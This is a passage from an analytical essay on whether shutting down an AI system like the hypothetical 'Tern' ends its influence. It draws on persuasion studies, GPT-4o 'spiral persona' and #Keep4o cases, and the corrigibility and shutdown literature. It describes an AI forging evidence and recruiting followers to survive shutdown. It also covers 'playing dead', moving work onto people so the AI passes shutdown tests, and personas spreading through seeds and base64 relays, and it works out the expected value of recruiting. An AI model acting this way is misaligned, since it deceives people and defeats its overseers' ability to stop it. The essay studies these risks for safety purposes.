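A deceived person may also keep some of the responsibility. De Marco and Cyr see no need to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, as some people do, so that the manipulator's share reduces the victim's. A nurse who ignored a warning on the label might be to blame for her carelessness while the man was fully to blame for the murder.

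In the forged survey case, a court might regard Omar as innocent and then have trouble finding anyone guilty. It could convict an operator who had told Tern to forge evidence. But if Tern forged the survey without being told to, the operator may have been careless but not have intended to deceive anyone, and current criminal law has no way to convict Tern. Omar would not become part of the software just because no human was guilty.

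### How much AI systems persuade, and for how long

An operator might also want to know how many people like Omar a system like Tern could produce. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

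The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time for research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

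The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. So Omar may not be able to tell which version of the story he is in, and an investigator who interviews him might not be able to either. However, the researchers had asked the models to persuade with information and did not set out to test deliberate deception, which might be easier to notice.

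In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals. Few earlier studies had waited as long. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured political attitudes after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured moral judgments after two weeks, and *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured intellectual humility, the readiness to recognise that one may be wrong, after the same interval. The table gives each effect relative to a comparison condition. The studies use different scales, so effects can only be compared within a row.

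| Study and outcome | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: policy attitudes, AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: policy attitudes, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, too small to detect reliably |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion*: policy attitudes, GPT-4o | Full effect | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
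| *Brief chatbot interactions*: index of moral persuasion | 0.107 | 0.128 after two weeks |
| *General Intellectual Humility*: humility score | 0.187 | 0.187 after two weeks |

An effect can last two weeks and still fade within the year, so the two-week results are consistent with the later decline. The moral judgments study was small, with about 45 people in the later comparison. Most people whom Tern persuaded in one conversation would probably drift back towards their old views, whether or not the operator deleted Tern.

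A small average shift can include a few people who changed a great deal. The average would be 1.9 points if everyone moved by 1.9 points, but also if five people in a hundred moved by 38 points and the rest did not move. The second case would matter much more to the builder of a dam, because those five might start campaigns.

Changing what people think is also different from getting them to act. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than the comparison group, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between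 how well AI conversations changed attitudes and how well they changed behaviour. In one of its studies, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to change their behaviour.

Omar took up a project, made plans for it and kept working at it for months. None of these experiments measured anything like that. Signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus takes a moment. The participants also talked to a stranger for a short time, whereas Omar went back to Tern for weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset meant for studying how such influence develops, is closer to his experience because its participants discussed a single topic with the same model over four weeks. The topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation.

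If the effect of a conversation usually fades, something must be sustaining Omar's goal a year later. It may be his own reading, his friends in the valley or the satisfaction of a small victory. This gives him a stronger claim to the goal on Mele's account, which includes the capacity to sustain one's values as well as to assess them. The deceived Omar has a weaker claim if his goal lasts because Tern taught him to ignore its critics, although that habit is now his and only he can break it.

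### Beliefs that depend on constant conversation

Some people talk to a chatbot every day about something they believe, and the belief may depend on those conversations. Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that a delusion can be distributed between a user and a chatbot, emerging through their interaction instead of passing from one to the other. The extent to which it is distributed depends on factors such as how much the user trusts the chatbot, how easily she can reach it and how closely it adapts to her.

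Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. In the weeks before, he had discussed his plan with Sarai, a chatbot companion on the app Replika, and Sarai told him the plan was wise and that he was well trained. Osler thinks Sarai was both a tool for storing and developing his ideas, like a journal, and something like another person who confirmed that his ideas were real, though a human friend might have looked worried.

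The plan was Chail's, and Sarai had no campaign for him to join, so he was not a follower in the sense that Omar is. If the delusion was partly in Sarai, then Chail's thinking had spread into the chatbot, not the chatbot's mind into him. Someone who accepts the coupling-constitution objection would say that Sarai only influenced him.

Osler's other main example suggests that some of these beliefs would end with the conversation. A man like Otto uses a chatbot instead of a notebook to remember his favourite places in New York. It invents a museum, which he "remembers" and goes looking for. If the company shuts the chatbot down, he can no longer look up the museum, and the false memory stops guiding him unless he has memorised the address or kept a picture.

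Chail's belief was different because he already had it when he confided in Sarai. Without the chatbot he would have lost its encouragement, but not the belief. Clinicians define delusions partly by their persistence despite clear evidence against them, so a chatbot's silence might not end one. Osler also suggests that the written record of such conversations may have served as proof that someone else agreed. A user who saved the record could keep rereading it after the chatbot was gone.

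If Omar's conviction depended on Tern telling him every evening that he was right, the shutdown would test it. He might lose interest within a month, as a person may give up running when her partner moves away. Or he might get the same encouragement from people who agree with him.

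## What followers did when a chatbot model was retired

No one appears to have deleted a system like Tern and then tracked its followers. The closest real cases involve GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that some people treated as a friend or partner. Some spread texts on behalf of characters they had met while chatting with it. Others campaigned to keep the model when OpenAI withdrew it.

### Spiral personas

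For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were getting their users to do. She searched by hand in case an AI tool tampered with the results. She kept finding the same sequence, starting in about April 2025. A user would announce that a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a named character. The user and the character then posted together under a joint signature, and the user's earlier interests faded from the account. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because they keep returning to a mystical "Spiral", which seems to stand for self-awareness and unity among AIs.

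Many of these pairs took up a project. Some spread "seeds", short prompts meant to draw a similar persona out of someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. Others made "spores", files that describe one particular persona so that it can return in a new conversation or on another model. Dev's copies of Tern's memory files and prompts would be a spore. Users also founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and published long manifestos, often saying they wanted the manifestos to end up in the training data of later models.

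Some users did much the same job as Rosa, copying their chatbot's messages into Reddit and pasting the replies back so that two AI systems could talk. In one exchange the systems switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read without a decoder, and Lopez presumes that the two users no longer knew what they were passing on. A user who only relays messages they don't understand has nothing new to send once the chatbot stops.

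The original post calls the project "a very consistent development", but in *Parasitic AI*, her March 2026 article for the organisation CivAI, Lopez says a project followed in only about 30% of cases. She had recorded 115 cases by the time she discussed the post with its readers. If the 30% refers to those, that is about 35 people.

Lopez had no list of the whole population to sample from, so her estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 cases in total is a guess, and she says she isn't at all confident of it. The share with projects is probably too high, because someone who founds a forum is much easier to find than someone who talks to a persona in private. She also thinks heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. But she had no comparison group, so she can't tell whether these were more common among the people she found than among others who post in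 the same places.

### Whether the persona is the agent

Lopez believes that the persona is the agent in these cases and that the model is mainly its substrate. Her main reasons are that most large models could sustain a persona that had started on GPT-4o, and that the chatbot itself often guided the user through the move to another model. If she is right, OpenAI could retire GPT-4o without ending the agent, as long as someone had saved a good enough spore.

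The evidence that a persona survives a move to another model is anecdotal. One commenter under Lopez's post reported that a short text had brought back the same character on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though OpenAI's reasoning models soon dropped it. The commenter had also described months of grandiose delusions, and nobody else seems to have checked whether it was the same character. Another commenter compared these seed texts to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion transmits hardly any information, because the other protein could already take that shape. A seed might likewise set off a tendency that the new model already had.

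A researcher could test this by giving one seed text to several models and several seed texts to one model. If personas were more alike when they shared a seed than when they shared a model, most of the character would come from the text. The opposite result would mean that most of it came from the model.

Lopez's own view of how models work also gives reason to doubt that the persona is a lasting agent. She thinks the model selects a persona afresh for every token, based on which one best fits the conversation so far. If so, a persona lasts only while it remains the best fit, and its aims can drift as the conversation does. One could still call it an agent while it stays stable, but its stability would depend on the transcript and on a user who keeps the conversation on the same subject.

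### Parasites, memes, sympathy and training

Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis, and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. Parasitism in this sense doesn't require intentions. She thinks most of the personas she found do harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that some cases are only an unusual kind of friendship.

In biology, a parasite and its host are separate organisms, even when a fungus makes an ant climb to a high place and spreads its spores from there. Taken literally, parasitism is therefore a kind of influence, and Lopez's users would be separate agents from the personas they served.

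The forum post *Persona Parasitology* (2026) keeps the comparison to parasites but argues that the parasite is a meme, a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona might sincerely want to live in peace with people and still belong to a pattern that spreads at their expense. The post compares the pattern to a virus because it cannot act by itself, which makes the pattern a poor candidate for a surviving agent. It could outlast every copy of GPT-4o, as a chain letter can outlast its author, without having goals or representing anything.

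A commenter called nostalgebraist finds the talk of parasites unhelpful, arguing that people who think a sentient being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, and that if they are wrong about the being, their behaviour is misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compares the parasite account to describing Christianity as a text that makes its hosts put up large buildings and read it aloud there, which leaves out that Christians believe the text.

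Lopez replies that a fungus would still be a parasite even if the ant it infected felt happy and wanted to share the feeling. She also suspects that many users acted out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Other commenters think it more likely that these users already felt that way. But Lopez agrees that most of the users acted from ordinary motives such as altruism and curiosity. This concession matters more here than the dispute about the word "parasite", because a user who posts a manifesto believing that it will help someone is acting on her own judgement, as Omar does, even if the belief is false and came from a chatbot.

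Training could explain much of the behaviour without a parasite. A commenter under *Persona Parasitology* points out that vaguely spiritual text keeps some people talking for a long time. If training rewards a model for users' approval or engagement, the model could learn to produce such text and steer susceptible users towards it. The spores and coded messages would then be incidental. The timing gives this some support. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing like the full pattern before 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after an update on 27 March. She also found hardly any cases that didn't involve ChatGPT, although one man seems to have used only DeepSeek. The timing isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also let ChatGPT remember past conversations from 10 April and may have tested that feature earlier.

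These explanations can be true together. Training could have given GPT-4o a tendency to produce such personas, and users who felt sorry for them could have spread the results.

### Two withdrawals of one model

If the behaviour depended on GPT-4o, it should have declined when OpenAI withdrew the model. OpenAI withdrew it twice, so the episode is a rough natural experiment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reconstructs the dates, mostly from OpenAI's own records.

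| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which it restored within days |
| 27 September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Removed the developers' version that followed the one in ChatGPT |

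The August removal was brief, but afterwards newcomers to ChatGPT got GPT-5 by default. This could have reduced the number of new cases while established users went back to the old model. From September, ChatGPT could switch even users who had selected GPT-4o to another model when a conversation became emotional.

GPT-4o also didn't disappear altogether in February. Developers could still use a fixed version from November 2024, and some customised chatbots kept the model for longer. If Tern's operator did the same, it would close the public service but keep running an older version for some customers. The episode therefore can't show what followers do after a deletion they know is final.

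There was also no similar group of users who kept GPT-4o throughout, so nobody can say how much activity would have fallen without the retirement. Researchers could partly make up for this by comparing people whose personas ran on GPT-4o with people whose personas ran on other companies' models over the same months.

### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

Thousands of people objected to the first removal, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, retrieved the 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and agreed on ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the categories.

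The sample covers nine days on one platform. It leaves out everyone who didn't mind the change and everyone who minded but said nothing. People who post in public may also exaggerate their grief.

These campaigners may not have been followers. Residents who try to save a library are not carrying on the library's goal, because it doesn't have one. Likewise, the campaigners were followers only if GPT-4o had the goal of staying in service and they adopted it. Lopez wonders whether something like this happened. CivAI's article quotes an OpenAI employee who noticed that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. But someone who uses a chatbot for all her letters would use it for this one too, so the messages are weak evidence that the model had this goal. The campaigners also had plenty of their own reasons to want it back.

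Many campaigners had firm views about what they were losing. One wrote of a persona, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai found few stories about moving a companion to another service, and suggests that users who saw their companion as inseparable from the model did not think a move was possible. An earlier study by Jaime Banks looked at the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, and found that some users who thought of their companion as portable did try to recreate it on another service.

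Followers, like philosophers, disagree about whether a persona can survive a change of model, and what they believe affects what they do. Rui's friend had to persuade OpenAI to reverse its decision, while someone with a spore needed only another chatbot. Both may still have been attached to the same sort of thing, since Loi suggests that people can be attached to a recognisable character even when nobody has settled what has that character.

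Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting rose sharply after the retirement announcement, peaked around the retirement itself and then gradually declined. People used the hashtag on 241 of the 243 days, so they must have used it on at least 44 of the 46 days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

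This is the best available evidence that activity on behalf of a model can outlast its retirement, though only by about six weeks. The daily totals don't show whether the same people kept posting or newcomers replaced them. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to sort the posts by subject, and it could not assign a main theme to 23% of those with enough content to classify. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or ways of moving elsewhere. The sorting may have been rough, but this result agrees with Lai's finding that few people wrote about taking a companion to another service.

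### How many spiral accounts went quiet

Lopez noticed a decline in posts about the Spiral in August 2025. Many people in these communities grieved over GPT-4o, but some also began to write about their old interests again, in their own words. She reports in CivAI's article that about half of the accounts she was tracking have stopped posting about the Spiral since that month.

In a later forum comment, someone who is probably Lopez, since they had gone back to the cases they "originally tracked", wrote that about half were still active in December. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o by then and did not retire it until February. The active accounts may have been using the model all along, so the count is no evidence of whether they could continue without it. The commenter guessed that the number had fallen further since, but had not checked.

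The moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI had the impression that such submissions had fallen to between a half and a third of their earlier level, but had not analysed any data. The commenter who blames training says that new cases "at scale" seem to have stopped when GPT-4o was retired, but gives no numbers.

Even a well-measured fall could have several causes. Experiments with chatbots have found that persuasion often fades. Some users had already given up before August, most often because the chatbot told them too obvious a lie. Another user believed for six months that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious, until a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the story and the persona disowned it. Lopez suspects the persona was only telling the user what they now wanted to hear. Some accounts may also have moved to private groups, where she would not have seen them.

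### What the evidence can decide

The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect once a model has gone.

| Explanation | What should happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The persona is the agent | It continues wherever someone runs a good spore | Users report successful moves, but nobody has measured the likeness |
| A meme is spreading | It carries on through other models, and its variants grow apart | Some spread to other models; no published comparison of variants |
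| Users are trying to help | They continue while they believe that help is needed and possible | #Keep4o posts continued for weeks after the retirement |
| GPT-4o had a trained habit | New cases become rare | Informal reports of a fall |
| Some followers only relay messages, and others act for themselves | Relays stop or repeat themselves, and the others adapt | Campaigners responded to new events; nobody has compared them with relays |

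The evidence favours a trained habit as the main reason so many cases began with GPT-4o, though this doesn't explain why seeds also worked on GPT-5. A model may need a particular kind of training to produce these personas unprompted, but much less training to continue one that a user brings to it. Lopez similarly says that GPT-4o started most of the cases but that many models could sustain them.

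*Persona Parasitology* makes the most specific predictions. Personas that depend on one long private relationship should do relatively little harm, because they need the user to stay well enough to keep talking. Those that spread through public posts can do more, because the user only has to function long enough to post. Those that spread through training data can do the most, because they no longer need the user once a manifesto is online. Variants should specialise in different ways of spreading within about a year. Useful behaviours such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights should persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols should be easier to replace. If companies try to suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. The prediction about overall harm is less certain, but it is for more mild cases and continuing severe ones, with fewer in between.

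The post also says that its theory would be weakened if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026. That time has come, but nobody appears to have published a comparison. If the phenomenon has shrunk, a uniform result would be less damaging to the theory, because the post says variants may take longer to diverge when few people are affected. A decline would not clearly refute the theory, since lineages may often die out when companies replace the models they depend on. The post suggests, though, that replacement might instead favour patterns that can live on many models. Some commenters doubt that natural selection is the right framework, since companies design each new system deliberately and copy its weights without the small errors that evolution depends on.

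The philosophical accounts are harder to test. If a user's mind had extended into GPT-4o, removing the model should have damaged her ability to work, and some users said it did. But losing a tool that had never been part of her mind would have done the same. Either way, as with Rosa and Tern, her loss would not be evidence that any part of GPT-4o remained in her.

On List's account, the users of a hashtag are not a group agent unless they have some way of reaching decisions together. The peaks in posting could have occurred because thousands of people reacted separately to the same news, like the people in Searle's park when the rain starts, or because a well-run organisation planned its campaign around those dates. About 11% of the classifiable posts dealt with petitions and other collective action, so some users were coordinating. To find out whether any of them formed a group agent, someone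 would have to study how they made decisions rather than only count their posts.

GPT-4o's retirement raises a difficulty for a goal-based account that Tern's case does not. Omar can stop a dam without Tern, but the campaigners who wanted GPT-4o kept in service could succeed only by getting OpenAI to run the model again, which they did within days in August 2025. Even if the model had the goal of staying in service, its followers achieved it by persuading the operator to restore the model, not by taking its place as an agent.

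Causal tests are the most practical way to learn more. Researchers could follow the same accounts from before 13 February 2026 until several months afterwards, and record who had pasted in a chatbot's words (the relays) and who had written their own. If the relays fell silent or repeated old messages while the others found new ways to campaign, that would support the distinction between Rosa and Omar. If the relays pasted in text from another chatbot, the researchers would need to find out whether they were still working for the old persona or had started working for a new one.

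## When a shutdown counts as complete

OpenAI could be sure that it had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without knowing what the model's admirers would do next. Whether an operator in that position should call the shutdown complete depends on what the shutdown was supposed to stop. AI safety researchers have mostly defined shutdown for software, though since 2015 some of their definitions have also covered anything else the software has started.

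### From one machine to its successors

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it. The system must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

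Soares and colleagues study shutdown in a simple model. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function describes the agent's ordinary task and another rewards shutting down. At first, only the agent's final action determines whether it has shut down. Once the agent can build successors, the score for shutting down also depends on whether it built any that cannot be stopped.

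One proposal, utility indifference, is meant to make the agent not care whether anyone presses the shutdown button. If the programmers press it, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction. The correction is the ordinary utility the agent would have expected without a press, minus the shutdown utility it expected with one. This removes the agent's reason to spend resources on changing the chance of a press, but it also removes its reason to make sure its successors can be shut down.

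Suppose that an agent on a building site is writing software for its cranes. It expects 10 units of ordinary utility if it leaves out the code that would make them halt safely, and 9 if it includes the code. Leaving the code out would do 1,000 units of damage in a shutdown. If the programmers press the button, the agent's totals are

without the code: −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10

with the code: 0 + (9 − 0) = 9

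so it leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however large the damage. If recruiting people made Tern even slightly more effective while it ran, an indifferent Tern would recruit them, even if nobody could ever call them off.

Soares and colleagues also found it hard to say what shutting down means. A program on a single computer can save itself to disk and turn off the power. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people if it let go of its machinery at once. If it had to take down what it had built, parts of the agent would need to stay active for hours or days. An agent that had spent weeks persuading people could either stop or try to undo its work, which would take more persuasion.

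### A car factory and a hobby club

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, looks for a way to give an agent an incentive to stop its subagents. He simulates an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button, and loses 2 points for each one afterwards. The agent can build a second assembly line for petrol cars, controlled by a subagent, and can choose whether the subagent will obey a stop signal. Both versions cost the same.

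With only a correction for indifference, the agent has no preference between versions of the line it could build. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which an agent pursuing the shutdown goal could not reach a minimum score, and the agent then builds the version it can stop.

This works only for things that the shutdown goal measures. If the subagent makes petrol engines instead of whole cars, its work does not affect the score, and the agent has no reason to make the subagent stoppable. Holtman expects that agents will usually want to control their subagents anyway, because their plans may change. He also suggests that society could make stoppable components the cheapest ones to buy. Neither idea applies well to people. Tern had less control over Omar than over Rosa, yet Omar was better able to continue without it. Campaigners are also not products, so price cannot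 favour stoppable ones.

Holtman's model can include people in the same way as machines. He does not assume that an agent will see any logical difference between a mechanical device it controls with digital commands and a human it controls by sending messages. But he does distinguish between what the agent is allowed to do to people and to machines. He imagines an agent that starts and subsidises a hobby club, whose members enjoy building petrol engines, and uses the engines in its cars. When people press the button, the agent will probably stop the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it also has the right to disband the club, and whether it would have to stop the members from founding another with their own money.

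He suggests starting from property rights, so that "stop" would apply to physical processes in the parts of the world the agent owns. A shutdown would then cover Tern's servers and any money it was paying people, but not the letters Rosa writes on her own computer.

### Carey and Everitt's model

Carey and Everitt represent the shutdown problem as a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the AI system's first decision, which can affect H, the human's instruction. H = 0 is a request to shut down. D₂ is the system's decision about how to respond. S represents whether the system and any subagents have shut down, with S = 0 meaning that they have. U is the human's utility. The model can include other variables and other arrows between these five.

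For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might, at D₁, steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop. At D₂, after a request to stop, it might open a new chat window and carry on.

Carey and Everitt use separate variables for the system's decision (D₂) and whether it shuts down (S) because the two can differ. If the system created subagents at D₁ that ignore shutdown commands, it may be unable to comply fully later, even if it decides to obey. And if a human pulls the plug, the system stops whatever it decides.

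They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone gives the shutdown instruction, the system and its subagents are certain to shut down. The "do" means that the instruction comes from outside the model, so the condition also covers requests that the human would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | the human's information] < E[U₍S=0₎ | the human's information], then H = 0. The human asks for a shutdown whenever the available information implies that letting the system continue would be worse. The system must ensure that the human is vigilant in this sense.
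- **Caution:** E[U₍S=0₎] ≥ 0. The human's expected utility after a shutdown is at least zero, which stands for a neutral level.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the human asks for a shutdown and the system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good. The result is therefore no worse than always shutting down, which caution ensures would not be harmful.

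Without the caution condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A system that had taken over a hospital's records might be doing harm, but a vigilant human would not ask for it to be shut down if that would do more harm.

Carey and Everitt note that what shutdown means has received little attention. They say that switching a system off directly may be dangerous if it controls an electricity network, and ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. They think the system should ideally "cease its influence on the world" and responsibly return control to the user. Ceasing influence could mean that Tern stops exerting new influence, which it did when the operator deleted it. It could also mean that Tern's earlier influence stops having effects, which no operator could make happen for someone like Omar.

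### Definitions that cover only the agent

Other definitions leave subagents out. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He says in a note that corrigibility requires more, including that the agent remain correctable as it creates subagents.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adapts Thornley's version. He wants agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and do not try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursue their goals competently. He refers to circumstances because people may want different behaviour in different situations, and to requests because a shutdown need not involve a button. He drops the rule against causing a shutdown because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well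 to encourage one. He also explicitly sets aside Soares and colleagues' requirement that a system preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down as it evolves.

Tern could meet Thorstad's conditions and still leave any number of followers behind. Those conditions are reasonable for his main question, how hard it would be to design agents that stop when asked. But the debate he joins began with the objection that AI poses little existential risk because people could shut down a malfunctioning system. For that objection to hold, a shutdown would have to prevent catastrophe as well as stop the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process may cross organisational boundaries or produce outputs that other people have already acted on. Switching off the original system may still help in such cases, but the wider process can continue.

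In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) define shutdown as reaching one of a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave. They let users of their model decide whether to also require that the agent got there without creating remote subagents, though they admit that this may be hard to measure in practice. They also describe "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. Dev's copies create a similar problem for Tern's operator, whose servers look equally inactive whether or not someone has the files elsewhere.

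Lawmakers have also defined shutdown in terms of software. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, where the developer controlled them. The definition did not mention people who carry on a model's work. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

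### Followers in S or in U

Followers can fit into Carey and Everitt's model in two ways. If they count as subagents, S does not indicate a shutdown as long as they keep acting for the goal. If they count as separate people, S can indicate a shutdown even while they keep acting, and any harm they do lowers U.

To compare these readings, suppose that the dam would protect a town from floods, so stopping it would reduce the human's utility by 10 units, and that Tern's other work has been worth 2 units. The probability that the dam is stopped is 0.8 if Tern and its followers both work against it, 0.5 if only the followers do, and 0.1 if neither does.

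| | Tern runs | Only the followers continue | Tern and the followers have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the dam is stopped | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Human's expected utility | 2 − 8 = −6 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| S if followers are subagents | Not shut down | Not shut down | Shut down |
| S if followers are separate people | Not shut down | Shut down | Shut down |

When the operator deletes Tern, the result is the state in the middle column. If the followers are subagents, Tern fails the obedience condition, because the human asked for a shutdown and S does not show one. But it meets the caution condition, because a real shutdown would also stop the followers and leave the human with an expected utility of 1. If the followers are separate people, Tern has obeyed but fails the caution condition, because the human's expected utility after the shutdown is −3.

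So Tern is at fault on each reading, but in some cases there is a fault on one reading but not on another. If Tern's other work had been worth 6 units instead of 2, the middle column would have an expected utility of 1. Tern would then meet the caution condition on the second reading, even though its followers were doing just as much harm. Carey and Everitt accept a similar result for manipulation, which their conditions permit if the system does enough good to make up for it.

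On the second reading, there is also nothing wrong if the human doesn't mind what the followers do. In the original case, the campaign is lawful and the operator may not care whether anyone builds the dam. If so, U gives no reason to object to Omar, but the first reading still implies that the shutdown has failed.

Vigilance may not help when the followers are separate people. Suppose they have become as effective without Tern as with it, so the chance of stopping the dam is 0.8 either way. Shutting Tern down would no longer make the human better off, so a vigilant human would not need to request it. Tern would fail only the caution condition.

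### Whether S should include people

The conclusion that followers are not parts of Tern does not by itself exclude them from S. Carey and Everitt include software subagents, even though a subagent may also be an agent distinct from the system that created it. A definition of shutdown could include people in the same way without claiming that Tern survives in them.

An operator can end a program without asking, but it can only ask Omar to stop, and he may refuse. In many countries he has a legal right to believe that the dam is a mistake and to say so, whoever convinced him. The same difficulty arises with Holtman's hobby club, because its members might want to go on building engines for reasons of their own. An operator that treated Omar's campaign as an unfinished technical task would be claiming authority over him that it does not have.

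If persuading someone counted as creating an agent, the operator might also never be able to report a complete shutdown. Omar could campaign for another forty years and convince his sister, who could convince her colleagues. Soares and colleagues' requirement sets no limit on how many steps can separate a new agent from the original system, so everyone who took up the cause through Omar might count too. An operator that could never meet the criterion would have less reason to take it seriously.

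Counting people as subagents could even encourage the wrong kind of influence. If Soares and colleagues' rule about new agents applied to people, it would favour obedient followers like Rosa over independent ones like Omar. Tern would comply better by training its followers to give up their convictions on command than by showing them accurate flood maps and letting them decide. It could avoid the problem by persuading nobody, but then it could hardly draft objections to a dam.

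But excluding people altogether would leave a loophole. A system that expected a shutdown could move its work from software to people. It might pay strangers to carry out a list of tasks, such as sending messages, transferring money and running errands, and then shut down as soon as the operator asked. If it had given the same list to a program, S would show that the shutdown was incomplete. A developer that tested only for surviving software would give the system a reason to use people instead.

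*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method for turning recorded tasks into shutdown tests by inserting a shutdown request partway through and recording the agent's response. This is a sensible way to find agents that refuse to stop, but an agent that had already arranged for people to finish its work could comply at once and pass.

The loophole is a good reason to look at what a system has asked people to do, but it does not require treating those people as subagents. The operator can cancel the system's payments and withdraw its list, leaving the people free to decide what to do next. If they do harm, the model can record it in U. People running Tern's program by hand would be an exception, because they would be keeping Tern itself running, and S should not show a shutdown until they stopped.

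### What recruiting followers is worth

Leaving people out of S does not remove a system's incentive to recruit them. Suppose Tern cares only about stopping the dam, the probabilities are the same as before, and, for simplicity, its chance of success while it runs is 0.8 with or without followers. Without followers, a shutdown would lower that chance from 0.8 to 0.1, a loss of 0.7. With followers, the chance would fall only to 0.5, a loss of 0.3.

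If there is a 50% chance of a shutdown, Tern's overall chance of success is

without followers: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

with followers: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Recruiting followers is therefore worth 0.2. Its value is the probability of a shutdown multiplied by the difference followers make after one, so at a 10% chance of shutdown it would be worth only 0.04.

If Tern's goal is one that anyone could achieve, this calculation is the same whether the followers are parts of Tern or separate people. It would change if the goal were indexical, meaning that Tern itself had to achieve it, because success by separate people would not count. An operator that expects a system to have the first kind of goal can therefore worry about recruitment without first settling what the system is.

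Recruiting followers might help Tern even if it attracted the operator's attention. If recruiting made a shutdown certain, Tern's chance of success would be 0.5, still higher than the 0.45 it would have without followers, so the threat of shutdown would not be enough to deter Tern from recruiting.

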